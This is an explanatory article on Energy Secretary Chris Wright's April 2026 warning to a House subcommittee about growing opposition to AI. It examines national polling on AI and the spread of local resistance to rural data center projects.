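# Energy Secretary Chris Wright's April 2026 warning about public opposition to AI

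## What Wright told Congress in April 2026

On April 15, 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that the country was "going very negative on AI" and that opposition to the technology was a real and growing risk, above all in rural America. He was speaking in the last exchange of a hearing on his department's budget. The administration he serves wants AI development to go faster, and his department runs one of its main AI programs. By that spring, residents in many parts of the country were fighting plans for data centers, the large buildings full of servers that run AI systems, and electricity prices had become a political grievance.

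Representative Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, prompted Wright's warning by telling him that there were "more political signs against AI in our region than for candidates" in the coming elections. She said she could not predict what the backlash would look like, "but I'm telling you it's coming." FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported both quotations in *Energy secretary sees 'growing' opposition to AI as 'very real' risk*.

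Kaptur's explanation concerned land and electricity. Large companies were buying big tracts of countryside and dealing with township trustees, the elected officials who run Ohio's townships. Residents feared that projects which drove up their utility bills would leave them "overpowered", according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Kaptur asked Wright to steer developers away from farmland and toward brownfields (disused and often polluted industrial land) and city industrial sites, where power lines already exist. She also suggested that he work with the federal housing department on a way to reuse old industrial buildings. Someone had to explain at the local level what all this would mean, she said, according to *House Appropriations Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Subcommittee Budget Hearing* (2026), a memo on the session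 by the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid.

Wright agreed with almost all of it. He said the risk was "very real" and "growing, particularly across rural America." On industrial land, he gave the example of an old site at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the department had announced plans for a data center. On bills, he cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which seven technology companies promised in March to shield other customers from the cost of powering their data centers. He said halting AI development and investment would be "a loss to America". "We need to change the public perception of AI," he said, and if "we don't market it better" and communicate it better, "we're at risk."

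Wright claimed that public opposition could slow or stop AI development in the United States, and that better communication would reduce that opposition. Either claim could be true without the other. Opposition might be a serious obstacle that marketing can't reduce, for instance if residents understand a project but dislike its terms. It might also be loud but have little effect on how much companies build.

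### The date and the exact words

The exchange took place on Wednesday, April 15, not on a Thursday as FedScoop reported. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) scheduled Wright to appear before its energy and water subcommittee at 2 p.m. that day. Kaptur is the senior Democrat on that panel, and the memo by Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, which has the same date, lists her exchange with Wright as the final item before adjournment. The memo's account closely matches FedScoop's, including the description of the risk as "very real" and growing in rural America.

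The mix-up probably arose because Wright testified again the next morning, before the energy subcommittee of a different committee, Energy and Commerce. The same firm's memo on that hearing, *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing on The Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does not list Kaptur as attending. That alone is weak evidence, since the list also omits at least four members who asked questions that day, but together with the Wednesday memo it leaves little doubt about the date. The American Public Power Association's summary treats the two hearings as one, so it doesn't help establish the date.

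All of Wright's quotations above, and Kaptur's lines about signs and backlash, come from FedScoop. Her requests about brownfields and old industrial buildings, and Wright's reply about Portsmouth, appear in these accounts only as paraphrase. The lobbying memo is a good guide to who spoke and in what order, but its exact phrasing is unreliable. A stray line in the middle of its opening statements refers to "a polished and corrected version of your transcript", which looks very much like chatbot output. The memo also attributes a passage about a 40 percent rise in gas prices to Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, while NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes it to Kaptur, so one of them has the wrong speaker. Readers can check the video of the session, *Energy Secretary Chris Wright Testifies During House Subcommittee Budget Hearing* (NTD, 2026).

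### Why an energy secretary speaks about AI

Before joining the government, Wright was chief executive of Liberty Energy, which does fracking and other work for oil and gas producers, and sat on the board of Oklo, a nuclear startup. At Liberty he also led an investment in the geothermal company Fervo Energy, as the interviewer Robinson Meyer noted in Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026). In office he has put fossil fuels and nuclear power first and attacked climate policy. Producers of gas, nuclear and geothermal power all hope to sell electricity to data centers, so Wright already knew the subject from business.

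His department has two stakes in AI. One is the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing to scientific research, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It draws on the department's 17 national laboratories and on universities and private companies. At the April hearing, subcommittee chairman Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee asked Wright about the program's goals. Wright called it the third large-scale mobilization of American science. He talked about turning cancers and other serious diseases into manageable conditions, and insisted that the program would speed up basic science, not replace it. In *Written Testimony of Secretary Christopher Wright* (2026), which he submitted to a Senate committee six days later, Wright asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories.

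The department also has a stake in the electricity grid. It pays for research and upgrades, helps defend the system against cyberattack, and can order power plants to stay open in an emergency, but it does not run the grid or set household rates. In his Senate testimony, Wright cited a July 2025 departmental report that found the grid under increasing strain because old plants were due to close while data centers and new factories were pushing up demand. He has used the emergency power, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to keep several coal plants running past their retirement dates. In September 2026, a federal court threw out one of these orders, for the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan (Hallas, 2026, *Federal court knocks down order saving Michigan coal plant*).

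Wright had to promote a technology that needs enormous amounts of power and also answer for whether everyone else would have enough. On April 15, members of Congress mostly wanted to talk about power for everyone else, specifically what it cost.

The hearing was Wright's first on Capitol Hill in nearly a year. The United States had gone to war with Iran at the end of February, and gasoline was above $4 a gallon, up more than a dollar since before the war. Kaptur opened by saying that electricity prices in her part of Ohio had doubled and that more than 80 million Americans were struggling to pay their utility bills. DeLauro pressed Wright on whether he had warned the president about how strikes would affect energy prices. Frank Mrvan, a Democrat from Indiana, attacked the order that kept a coal plant open in his district. A third-party report had estimated that returning the plant to service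 would cost $100 million, and federal regulators had allowed its owner to seek higher rates from the state. Wright answered that the cost of blackouts would be "immeasurable".

The proposed budget added to the friction. The department requested $53.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, nearly 10 percent more than the year before, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026). The request included $32.8 billion for the agency that looks after the nation's nuclear weapons and would cut everything else by 11 percent. It would end the program that insulates the homes of low-income families, which DeLauro said saves each of them nearly $400 a year. It would also cancel $15.2 billion of energy projects under the 2021 infrastructure law and use money from the same law for the AI supercomputers. Voters whose electricity bills have doubled could reasonably question those priorities.

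AI was a small part of the afternoon. Fleischmann asked about Genesis, and Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued that the country needed more energy to supply data centers and compete with China. *4 takeaways from Chris Wright's Capitol Hill appearance* (Portuondo and Tamborrino, 2026) lists energy prices, cancelled grants, solar power and permitting reform, but not AI. Public opposition came up only at the end, when a Democrat raised it and Wright agreed with her. His remark therefore looks more like a candid assessment than a prepared message, and he had little time to explain what he meant by it.

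### What a data center is, and who approves one

Every email, streamed film and chatbot answer passes through computers, most of which are in data centers. Sykes (2026) told a congressional hearing in February that the "cloud" is "not in the sky, it's in our backyards" (*Ranking Member Sykes Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting*). A data center looks like a warehouse from outside and holds rows of servers, along with the equipment that powers and cools them.

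Data centers have grown very quickly. One that Meta finished at Eagle Mountain, Utah, in 2024 has five halls, each more than four football fields long, with 2.4 million square feet of floor space in total, according to Brookings (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told lawmakers that the data centers then being planned were ten times larger than anything he had built seven years before, according to the House committee's page *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*. He said Google had needed its own substations even for the earlier ones.

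Engineers measure a data center's power demand in megawatts, or in gigawatts for the largest. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one big nuclear reactor. The average American home draws a little over one kilowatt across the year, so a data center running at one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 homes. Only the biggest AI projects approach that scale, but there are enough of them to change national forecasts. Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chaired the April 16 hearing, said that data centers could use as much as 17 percent of the country's electricity, 60 percent more than 2024 estimates.

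A county commission, city council or township zoning board usually decides whether a data center can be built in its area, and its members may never have handled anything larger than a subdivision or a gravel pit. Federal officials don't make that decision, at least on private land. The Mon Valley Independent (2026) reported that in early May 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously for two resolutions supporting a 40,000-acre (more than 60 square miles) data center project while residents screamed and booed.

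The developer also needs electricity. In most places that means a deal with the local utility, and a state commission regulates what the utility may charge and who pays for new lines and power plants. Federal agencies have a smaller role. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale power markets and transmission between states, and the Environmental Protection Agency writes the air and water pollution rules that a project with its own gas turbines must meet. The Energy Department can offer land it owns, as at Portsmouth, but it has no vote in Box Elder County.

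Wright's remedy seems a little odd because he talked about how the whole country perceives AI, while thousands of small elected boards make the decisions that could hold up construction. A national majority in favor of AI would not necessarily help a developer facing three hundred angry people at a township meeting. One board's refusal also does not stop AI development, because the developer can try the next county.

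### Three things that "opposition" can mean

Kaptur spoke of signs "against AI", but the reasons members gave at the hearing were the loss of land and the price of power, which are complaints about buildings. Wright moved back and forth between AI and the buildings in his reply. People in these debates use "opposition" for at least three attitudes, and someone can easily hold one without the others.

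People worry that AI itself will take jobs, spread falsehoods and prove impossible to control. The Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* reported an NBC poll from early March in which a majority of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Members of Congress share some of this unease. According to an account posted by Rep. Min's office, participants in a House Oversight roundtable held during the Iran war soon began discussing whether AI might dwarf every other problem the country faced. Wright does not dismiss the worry about jobs. "Is AI going to be disruptive? Of course," he said on May 7, according to The National's *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says* (2026), but he thought the benefits would be "massively larger".

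Some opponents object to data centers in general, as a matter of state or national policy. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium, a temporary halt to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a bill to impose one. Supporters may use AI every day and still think the construction boom is straining water and power supplies. The idea also divides Democrats. One of them, Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, called it "China First".

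Some people object to a particular data center near them, which they can do without having a view on machine intelligence. In Tucker County, West Virginia, developers want to build a data center campus, with its own gas power plant and diesel backup generators, on 10,000 acres between the small towns of Thomas and Davis. When Roll Call (2026) visited in the summer, almost every shop window in downtown Thomas, about a mile and a half from the site, had a sign against the project. Nikki Forrester, an organizer with the local group Tucker United, estimated that hundreds of residents backed the campaign. Their stated concerns included air and water pollution, and the public details of the plan kept changing.

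In practice these attitudes overlap. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* describes a meeting in Daviess County, Kentucky, where a resident named William Sunn asked officials to lean toward a moratorium so that people could first see the long-term effects. His request was partly about one county and partly about data centers anywhere. The article also quotes Josh Levi, head of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. Some in the industry blame Chinese influence for the backlash, and Levi did not rule that out, but he conceded that there was also "organic opposition in communities."

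The distinction matters for Wright's remedy because different things would change each of the three attitudes. Stories about cancer research might soften someone's unease about AI, but they would do little for a family worried about its well, who would want a different site, binding limits on water use, or nothing built at all. A credible guarantee on electricity bills might win over people who object to data centers because of the cost, but it would not ease a warehouse worker's fear for her job. Lee (2026), in testimony to a House small business subcommittee in January, emphasized process. She argued that without early involvement of residents and safeguards for local resources, communities are likely to see data centers as "liabilities rather than assets". Her approach involves communication, but it would require companies to disclose and negotiate, which goes well beyond marketing.

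Lee also found opposition emerging in cities, suburbs and tribal areas, so Wright's emphasis on rural America is incomplete. That emphasis may partly reflect where developers have been looking for land. At the same hearing, published as *Empowering Rural America Through Investment in Innovation*, the Republican chairman, Representative Ellzey, described data centers going up "far beyond traditional tech hubs".

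Kaptur wanted data centers built on old industrial land and local people told what was planned, but she was not asking anyone to stop building. When the Appropriations Committee took up the department's spending bill on May 20, five weeks after the hearing, House Democrats offered amendments to draw attention to data centers' energy and water use, as Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators add data center language to Energy-Water bill*.

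## How Americans saw AI by the spring of 2026

Wright's phrase "going very negative" implied both that public opinion of AI was getting worse and that it was becoming very negative. A single good poll can measure how negative opinion was, but showing that it was getting worse requires asking the same question more than once, and only a few pollsters had done so by April 2026.

NBC News (2026) published one of that spring's bleaker polls, for which two firms interviewed 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3. Fifty-seven percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 34 percent said the reverse. Voters also rated their feelings toward AI and various people and institutions, from very positive to very negative. Twenty-six percent felt positive about AI, 27 percent neutral and 46 percent negative. AI's balance of positive and negative ratings was slightly worse than that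 of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency, and slightly better than that of the Democratic Party.

Feelings about AI were much milder, though. Only 22 percent of voters chose "very negative" for AI, compared with 35 percent for the Democratic Party and 47 percent each for ICE and Donald Trump. NBC gave no earlier results for either of its AI questions, so its poll can't show whether opinion was changing.

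### Whether opinion was getting worse

The longest polling series comes from Pew, a nonpartisan research center in Washington. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists every result. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then jumped to 52 percent by early August 2023. It changed little after that, at 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, the latest result available when Wright spoke. (In June 2026 it was 52 percent.) Pew used a longer wording in 2021 but had adopted the current one by December 2022, so the wording does not explain the jump.

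By Pew's measure, the country turned against AI in the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out and almost three years before Wright's warning.

Gallup's series with Bentley University pointed the other way. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose over the same two years. The Gallup data available in April 2026 therefore suggested that Americans were warming to AI, although a new survey that summer found the "more harm" share back at 39 percent.

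The best evidence for Wright's warning came out about two weeks before he testified. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23. Asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good. In April 2025 the split had been 44 to 38. The 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm is too large to attribute to sampling error. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share expecting more good fell by only four points. This suggests that the rise came more from undecided people making up their minds than from people who had expected more good changing theirs, though polls that sample different people each year can't prove it.

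Other answers moved in the same direction. When Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated earlier questions, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56 to 70 percent, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in education had risen from 54 to 64 percent. Trust in the information AI produces was already low and barely changed.

YouGov, which polls online, found much less change over the same months. In March 2025, it asked Americans to pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 44 percent "skeptical". YouGov surveyed 1,099 adult citizens for *AI* (2026) from March 31 to April 2, two weeks before the hearing. The shares choosing "cautious" and "concerned" were unchanged, while the share choosing "skeptical" had dropped to 38 percent.

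YouGov has also asked repeatedly whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and the share answering "positive" has gone up and down without a clear trend. It was 36 percent in late April 2025 (*AI Uses*, 2025), 26 percent in January 2026 (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026), and 31 percent by early April.

The latest Pew and Gallup polls dated from 2025, so they could have missed a change in opinion over the winter, but YouGov's was recent enough to show one. On the day Wright spoke, the evidence that Americans had recently become more negative about AI came largely from Quinnipiac's polling.

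### What people were worried about

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 57 percent of whom rated AI's risks to society as high. When asked to explain the main reason in their own words, 27 percent of that group said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. This was a more common answer than jobs, which come up first in most political talk about AI. Another 18 percent mentioned misinformation, 17 percent the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11 percent crime and other malicious uses. One teacher in her forties wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" the curiosity and problem-solving that children need to develop.

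Some people's fear of losing control of AI extends to human extinction. A June poll by YouGov (2025) found that 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, up from 37 percent in March.

When asked directly about jobs, 70 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to mean fewer of them, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. That share was up from 21 percent a year before. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from April 17 to 20, just after the hearing, 63 percent said AI hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). American competitiveness with other countries was the only item on which more voters saw help than harm, by 38 to 32 percent. That narrow margin gives little support to a standard Republican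 argument, that competition with China is a reason to build quickly.

Many people also distrusted those leading AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 5 percent of adults said the people and organizations leading it represented their interests. Forty-seven percent said they did not, ten points more than in 2025, and most of the rest said they did not know enough to answer.

Medicine was the exception to Americans' pessimism about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 57 percent of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between February 17 and March 20 expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, while only 14 percent expected one on household utility costs. At the hearing, Wright had talked about making cancers manageable, which is roughly the only benefit of AI that most Americans already believed in.

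### Who was more negative

In Pew's June 2025 survey, nearly equal shares of Republicans (50 percent) and Democrats (51 percent) were more concerned than excited about AI. By the following spring, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans. Among Democrats, 49 percent told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. In the Fox poll, 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents had an unfavorable one.

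Those are different questions, so they don't prove that a gap opened up. Pew provides firmer evidence because it repeated the same question. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026 the positions had reversed, with 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats lacking confidence, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The change of party in the White House probably explains most of the reversal. Still, 52 percent of Republicans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

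Income made a bigger difference than party on that question. Among people in households earning under $50,000, 60 percent expected more harm and 26 percent more good. People in households earning over $200,000 were the only group in Quinnipiac's breakdown where more expected good than harm, by 52 to 41 percent. Women were more pessimistic than men, and blue-collar workers more than white-collar ones.

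Differences by age depended on the question. In Pew's 2025 survey, 56 percent of people over 65 were concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 47 percent of those under 30. But Gottfried and colleagues reported that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over. Perhaps older people dislike having AI around them now, while younger people will have to live with its effects for longer. In the Quinnipiac poll, Gen Z was the generation most likely to expect AI to cut jobs, at 81 percent.

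The national polls provided little evidence on Wright's point about rural America. Quinnipiac broke its results down by party, sex, education, generation, income and type of job, but not by whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Pew's 2025 breakdown left out place of residence too.

### Using AI and distrusting it

Meanwhile, Americans were quickly taking up AI. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reported in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in a year.

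Many Americans who used AI also doubted the information it gave them. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about seven in ten adults had used AI for something, and 76 percent thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. Given those figures, at least about four in ten adults must have been in both groups.

A person can find a chatbot useful for drafting a letter, check what it writes, and still expect AI to cost other people their jobs. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to be good.

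People who use AI often worry less about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 42 percent of those who interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, against 62 percent of those who did so less than once a week. This may be because optimists are more willing to try AI, not because using it reduces worry. Quinnipiac also found use and pessimism rising together, so opinion may not improve as use spreads. The link between knowledge and opinion is also mixed. Half of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything, but the second group was more likely to expect harm in daily life.

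### How the choice of answers changes the result

NBC and Fox each polled about a thousand registered voters, seven weeks apart. NBC found 26 percent positive toward AI, and Fox found 43 percent favorable. Opinion almost certainly did not improve that much in seven weeks. NBC offered "neutral" as an answer, and more than a quarter of voters chose it, whereas Fox reported only favorable and unfavorable opinions. Results in the other polls from that spring also varied with the answer choices.

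| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), Feb 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb 17–Mar 20 | 1,330 adult citizens | Impact on the US over 10 years | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| NBC News, Feb 27–Mar 3 | 1,000 registered voters | Feelings toward AI | 26% | 27% | 46% |
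| Quinnipiac University, Mar 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
| Balara (Fox News), Apr 17–20 | 1,001 registered voters | Opinion of AI | 43% | None reported | 54% |

When a question offers no middle answer, the positive and negative shares both grow, but the positive share grows more. The questions also differ in subject, so this comparison is only suggestive. If this pattern holds, a good number of people in the middle lean mildly in AI's favor, and committed critics make up somewhere above 40 percent of the public.

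The same pollster can get very different results when it words the answer choices differently. In a poll for *The Economist* from March 6 to 9, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly positive, entirely or mostly negative, or equally positive and negative. Only 16 percent gave a positive answer. Three weeks later, YouGov offered "very" and "somewhat" positive instead, and 31 percent gave a positive answer. Someone who expects AI to do a bit more good than harm can comfortably choose "somewhat positive" but may hesitate to choose "mostly positive".

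### "Very negative"

Few Americans chose the harshest answer in polls about AI. In both the NBC and Annenberg polls, 22 percent did, and in the poll for *The Economist*, 14 percent expected "entirely negative" effects. The highest comparable figure is the 38 percent who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned", and concern is milder than hostility. AI was also not an obvious voting issue. NBC's pollsters left it off their list of the most important issues facing the country, and only 1 percent of voters volunteered any issue not on the list.

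The polls supported Wright's claim that the public was negative about AI. More people were negative than positive in all five polls in the table, though Pew did not publish its February results until June and the Fox poll came out a week after he spoke. There was one strong piece of evidence, from Quinnipiac, that opinion had worsened over the past year, and some evidence against it. "Very negative" overstated how Americans felt about AI, but was closer to how they felt about living near data centers. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community.

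## How opposition to data centers spread through rural America

People in a few towns stopped data centers well before AI became a national argument. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, a small town on the Columbia River, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center project, and the new board cancelled it the next month. That year, more than 500 people went to a town council meeting in Warrenton, Virginia, where Amazon wanted to build a data center. Nearly 130 spoke against the plan, including the actor Robert Duvall, and by the end of 2024 every council member who backed it had lost their seat.

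Both cases come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first attempt to map the opposition nationally. In early 2025 it counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states, 42 of them in Virginia, where data centers had been spreading for years. Tom's Hardware reports that support for data centers among Virginia voters has fallen from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent. Indiana and Georgia became centers of opposition during 2025, and by March 2026 Data Center Watch had found groups in 49 states.

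About two weeks before Wright testified, Paul Wiseman, an analyst at the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, visited two small Georgia towns. In LaGrange, construction trucks drowned out conversation on a downtown corner. A few miles away in Hogansville, where a developer had proposed another data center, signs against data centers stood in "just about every other residential yard". Wiseman's account, published in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (Egan, 2026), sounds similar to what Kaptur described in Ohio. Egan also reported that someone had shot at the home of an Indiana politician who supported data centers, where a note under the doormat read "No Data Centers".

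### Why developers want rural land

An AI data center needs a lot of flat land and, above all, electricity. Developers look for places that high-voltage transmission lines already cross, because a new line can take years to approve and build. Many also want a gas pipeline nearby so they can generate power on site while they wait for a grid connection. Such places are often rural. A farm of several hundred acres may have a single owner, so a developer can assemble a site with a handful of contracts. The LaGrange site covers 271 acres, and the Hogansville site covers 437.

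Rural land is also cheap, and fewer people live close enough to hear a data center. Many states exempt servers and other data center equipment from sales tax, and counties can discount property tax.

The older data center markets are nearly full. In the first half of 2026, the vacancy rate in the main US markets fell to 1.4 percent, and Atlanta overtook northern Virginia as the busiest place for construction, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Local approval is now among the first things developers check, along with power and fiber-optic cable, so they highly value counties that have a transmission line and no organized opposition.

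### From land option to construction

A project usually begins in private. The developer, often through a company with an unfamiliar name, takes an option on the land, a contract that lets it buy the land later at an agreed price. It asks the utility whether the grid can supply the site. It may also ask county officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it tells them who will use the building. Residents can't object at this stage because they don't know about the plan.

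Most farmland is zoned for farming, so the developer then has to apply for rezoning or a special permit, and the plan becomes public. A planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board takes the final vote. Residents have the most power at this stage, because officials are free to refuse a rezoning and will need their votes later. In Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, the developers withdrew before an October 2025 meeting after the mayor, John Higdon, told them they faced unanimous defeat. Higdon told Fortune (2026) that messages from the public had run "999 to one against". If the council had approved the project, he said, "every person that voted for it would no longer be in office".

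A city council can still approve a data center that its planning commission has rejected. In Santa Clara, California, the commission rejected a data center in March 2024, but the city council approved it in August. Fort Worth's council also overruled its zoning commission that year.

Where zoning already permits data centers, a developer can build "by right", without a vote on whether the use is acceptable. After objections in Henrico County, Virginia, the company DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan, then proposed a much smaller building on a part of the site that needed no rezoning. Residents can try to prevent by-right construction by getting the zoning code changed. In October 2024, Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its list of permitted uses, which ended a $1.5 billion project.

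Approval of the rezoning still leaves several places where a project can get stuck:

- Many projects need an environmental review. Opponents in Hermantown, Minnesota, held up a campus several times the size of the Mall of America by arguing that the city's review was inadequate.
- The county may have promised tax breaks, and a newly elected board can reopen the deal. King George County, Virginia, did this to Amazon in 2024.
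- The utility has to build a substation and power lines, which may need a separate state hearing. Opponents of a project near Alexandria, Virginia, switched their efforts to the substation once the county had approved the building.
- Residents can comment when state regulators review the supply contract with the utility, but by this point they are mostly arguing about who pays.

Residents can also sue, and a developer may give up before the case ends. The largest project in the Data Center Watch report was the Prince William Digital Gateway, two companies' $24.7 billion plan to build data centers beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia. The county had approved the rezoning, and in October 2024 a judge dismissed one of at least three lawsuits against it, but the opponents appealed. In July 2026 one of the two companies, QTS, abandoned the project, according to S&P Global.

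Developers also have ways to proceed despite local opposition. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after residents voted against it.

### The complaints and the replies

Opponents of data centers often talk about preserving prime farmland and a way of life. Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* points out that people in the same kinds of places have made these arguments against solar and wind farms for years. This objection is the hardest for a developer to answer, because changing the design won't save the farmland. Kaptur's suggestion of using old industrial land would address it, but only where that land is large enough and has enough power.

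Companies have more room to negotiate over water. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, and in hot weather a large one can use as much as a small town. Companies answer that newer closed-loop systems reuse the same liquid. Critics reply that even an efficient system can strain local supplies when the campus is large enough, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both can be right, because the effect depends on the cooling design and on how much water the area has to spare. Closed-loop cooling also tends to use more electricity, which is another of the neighbors' complaints.

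Noise comes first from construction traffic, then from backup generators and cooling fans that run day and night. Distance reduces the noise a great deal. When DC Blox returned to Henrico County, it moved its building farther from homes and put it behind a self-storage facility.

The argument over taxes is more confusing because the two sides make different comparisons. Developers compare a data center with the farmland it replaces, which pays very little tax, so even a heavily discounted project looks like a windfall. The project in Matthews would have funded half the city's budget. Opponents compare what the company would pay with what it would owe at the normal rate. "Folks realize they're getting duped," Kerwin Olson, who runs an environmental and consumer group in Indiana, told Fortune (2025). Big projects in Minnesota and South Dakota were suspended in 2025 partly because lawmakers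 had second thoughts about tax breaks, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*.

Building a data center can employ hundreds of people or more for a few years, but running one takes very few workers for its size. The construction jobs are good for workers who can travel, but they do less for a town that hopes to keep its young people.

The promise of revenue has done little to change minds. Heatmap reported that when local officials rejected a Google data center in 2025, the school district that would have received the money declared its support for the project, and some of those officials criticized their colleagues for backing it.

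Secrecy makes all these disputes worse. In Howell, Michigan, so many people came to object to a data center that the city had to hold the hearing in a high school gymnasium, and the company behind the proposal was known only as a member of the Fortune 100. People who first hear of a project after officials have discussed it for months are likely to doubt whatever the developer tells them about water or taxes.

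Observers disagree about whether this opposition has anything to do with AI. Egan sees the same motives that drove opposition to fracking, wind farms and transmission lines, and not much hostility to technology. A writer in The Spectator who keeps a database of rejected renewable energy projects thinks the anger over data centers is different because more people share it and much of it is aimed at very rich technology executives and companies that people don't trust. Residents' complaints at hearings fit Egan's view better, although distrust of the companies would help explain why offers of money so often fail.

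### How many projects opponents stopped

FedScoop's story on Wright's testimony cited $18 billion of blocked projects and another $46 billion of delayed ones over two years. Those figures come from the first Data Center Watch report, whose research ended in March 2025, so they were a year old when Wright spoke.

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Its staff search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes over large data centers. They count a project as blocked if authorities rejected it or the developer withdrew it because of local opposition, and as delayed if opposition disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. 10a Labs sells the detailed editions, which gives it some reason to stress the risk, but it published every case behind the first set of totals.

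The newest edition covers April to June 2026 and came out that September. The table shows all the editions so far. The 2025 row includes the quarter shown in the row above it.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
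| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 2025 total is a little uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives it as $152 billion in one paragraph and $156 billion in another. Its *Q1 2026* described the early months of 2026 as a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. In the next quarter, the number of groups barely grew and the dollar value was lower than in the same months of 2025, but opponents disrupted more than twice as many projects as a year earlier.

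Lichtenberg's May 2026 article in Fortune reported six data center cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. These counts appear right after figures from Data Center Watch but seem to come from a different tracker. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) credits the 2024 and 2025 counts to Heatmap Pro, the research arm of Heatmap News. Data Center Watch counted 31 cancellations and 17 delays in 2025. A third tracker, Relae, found that opponents stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

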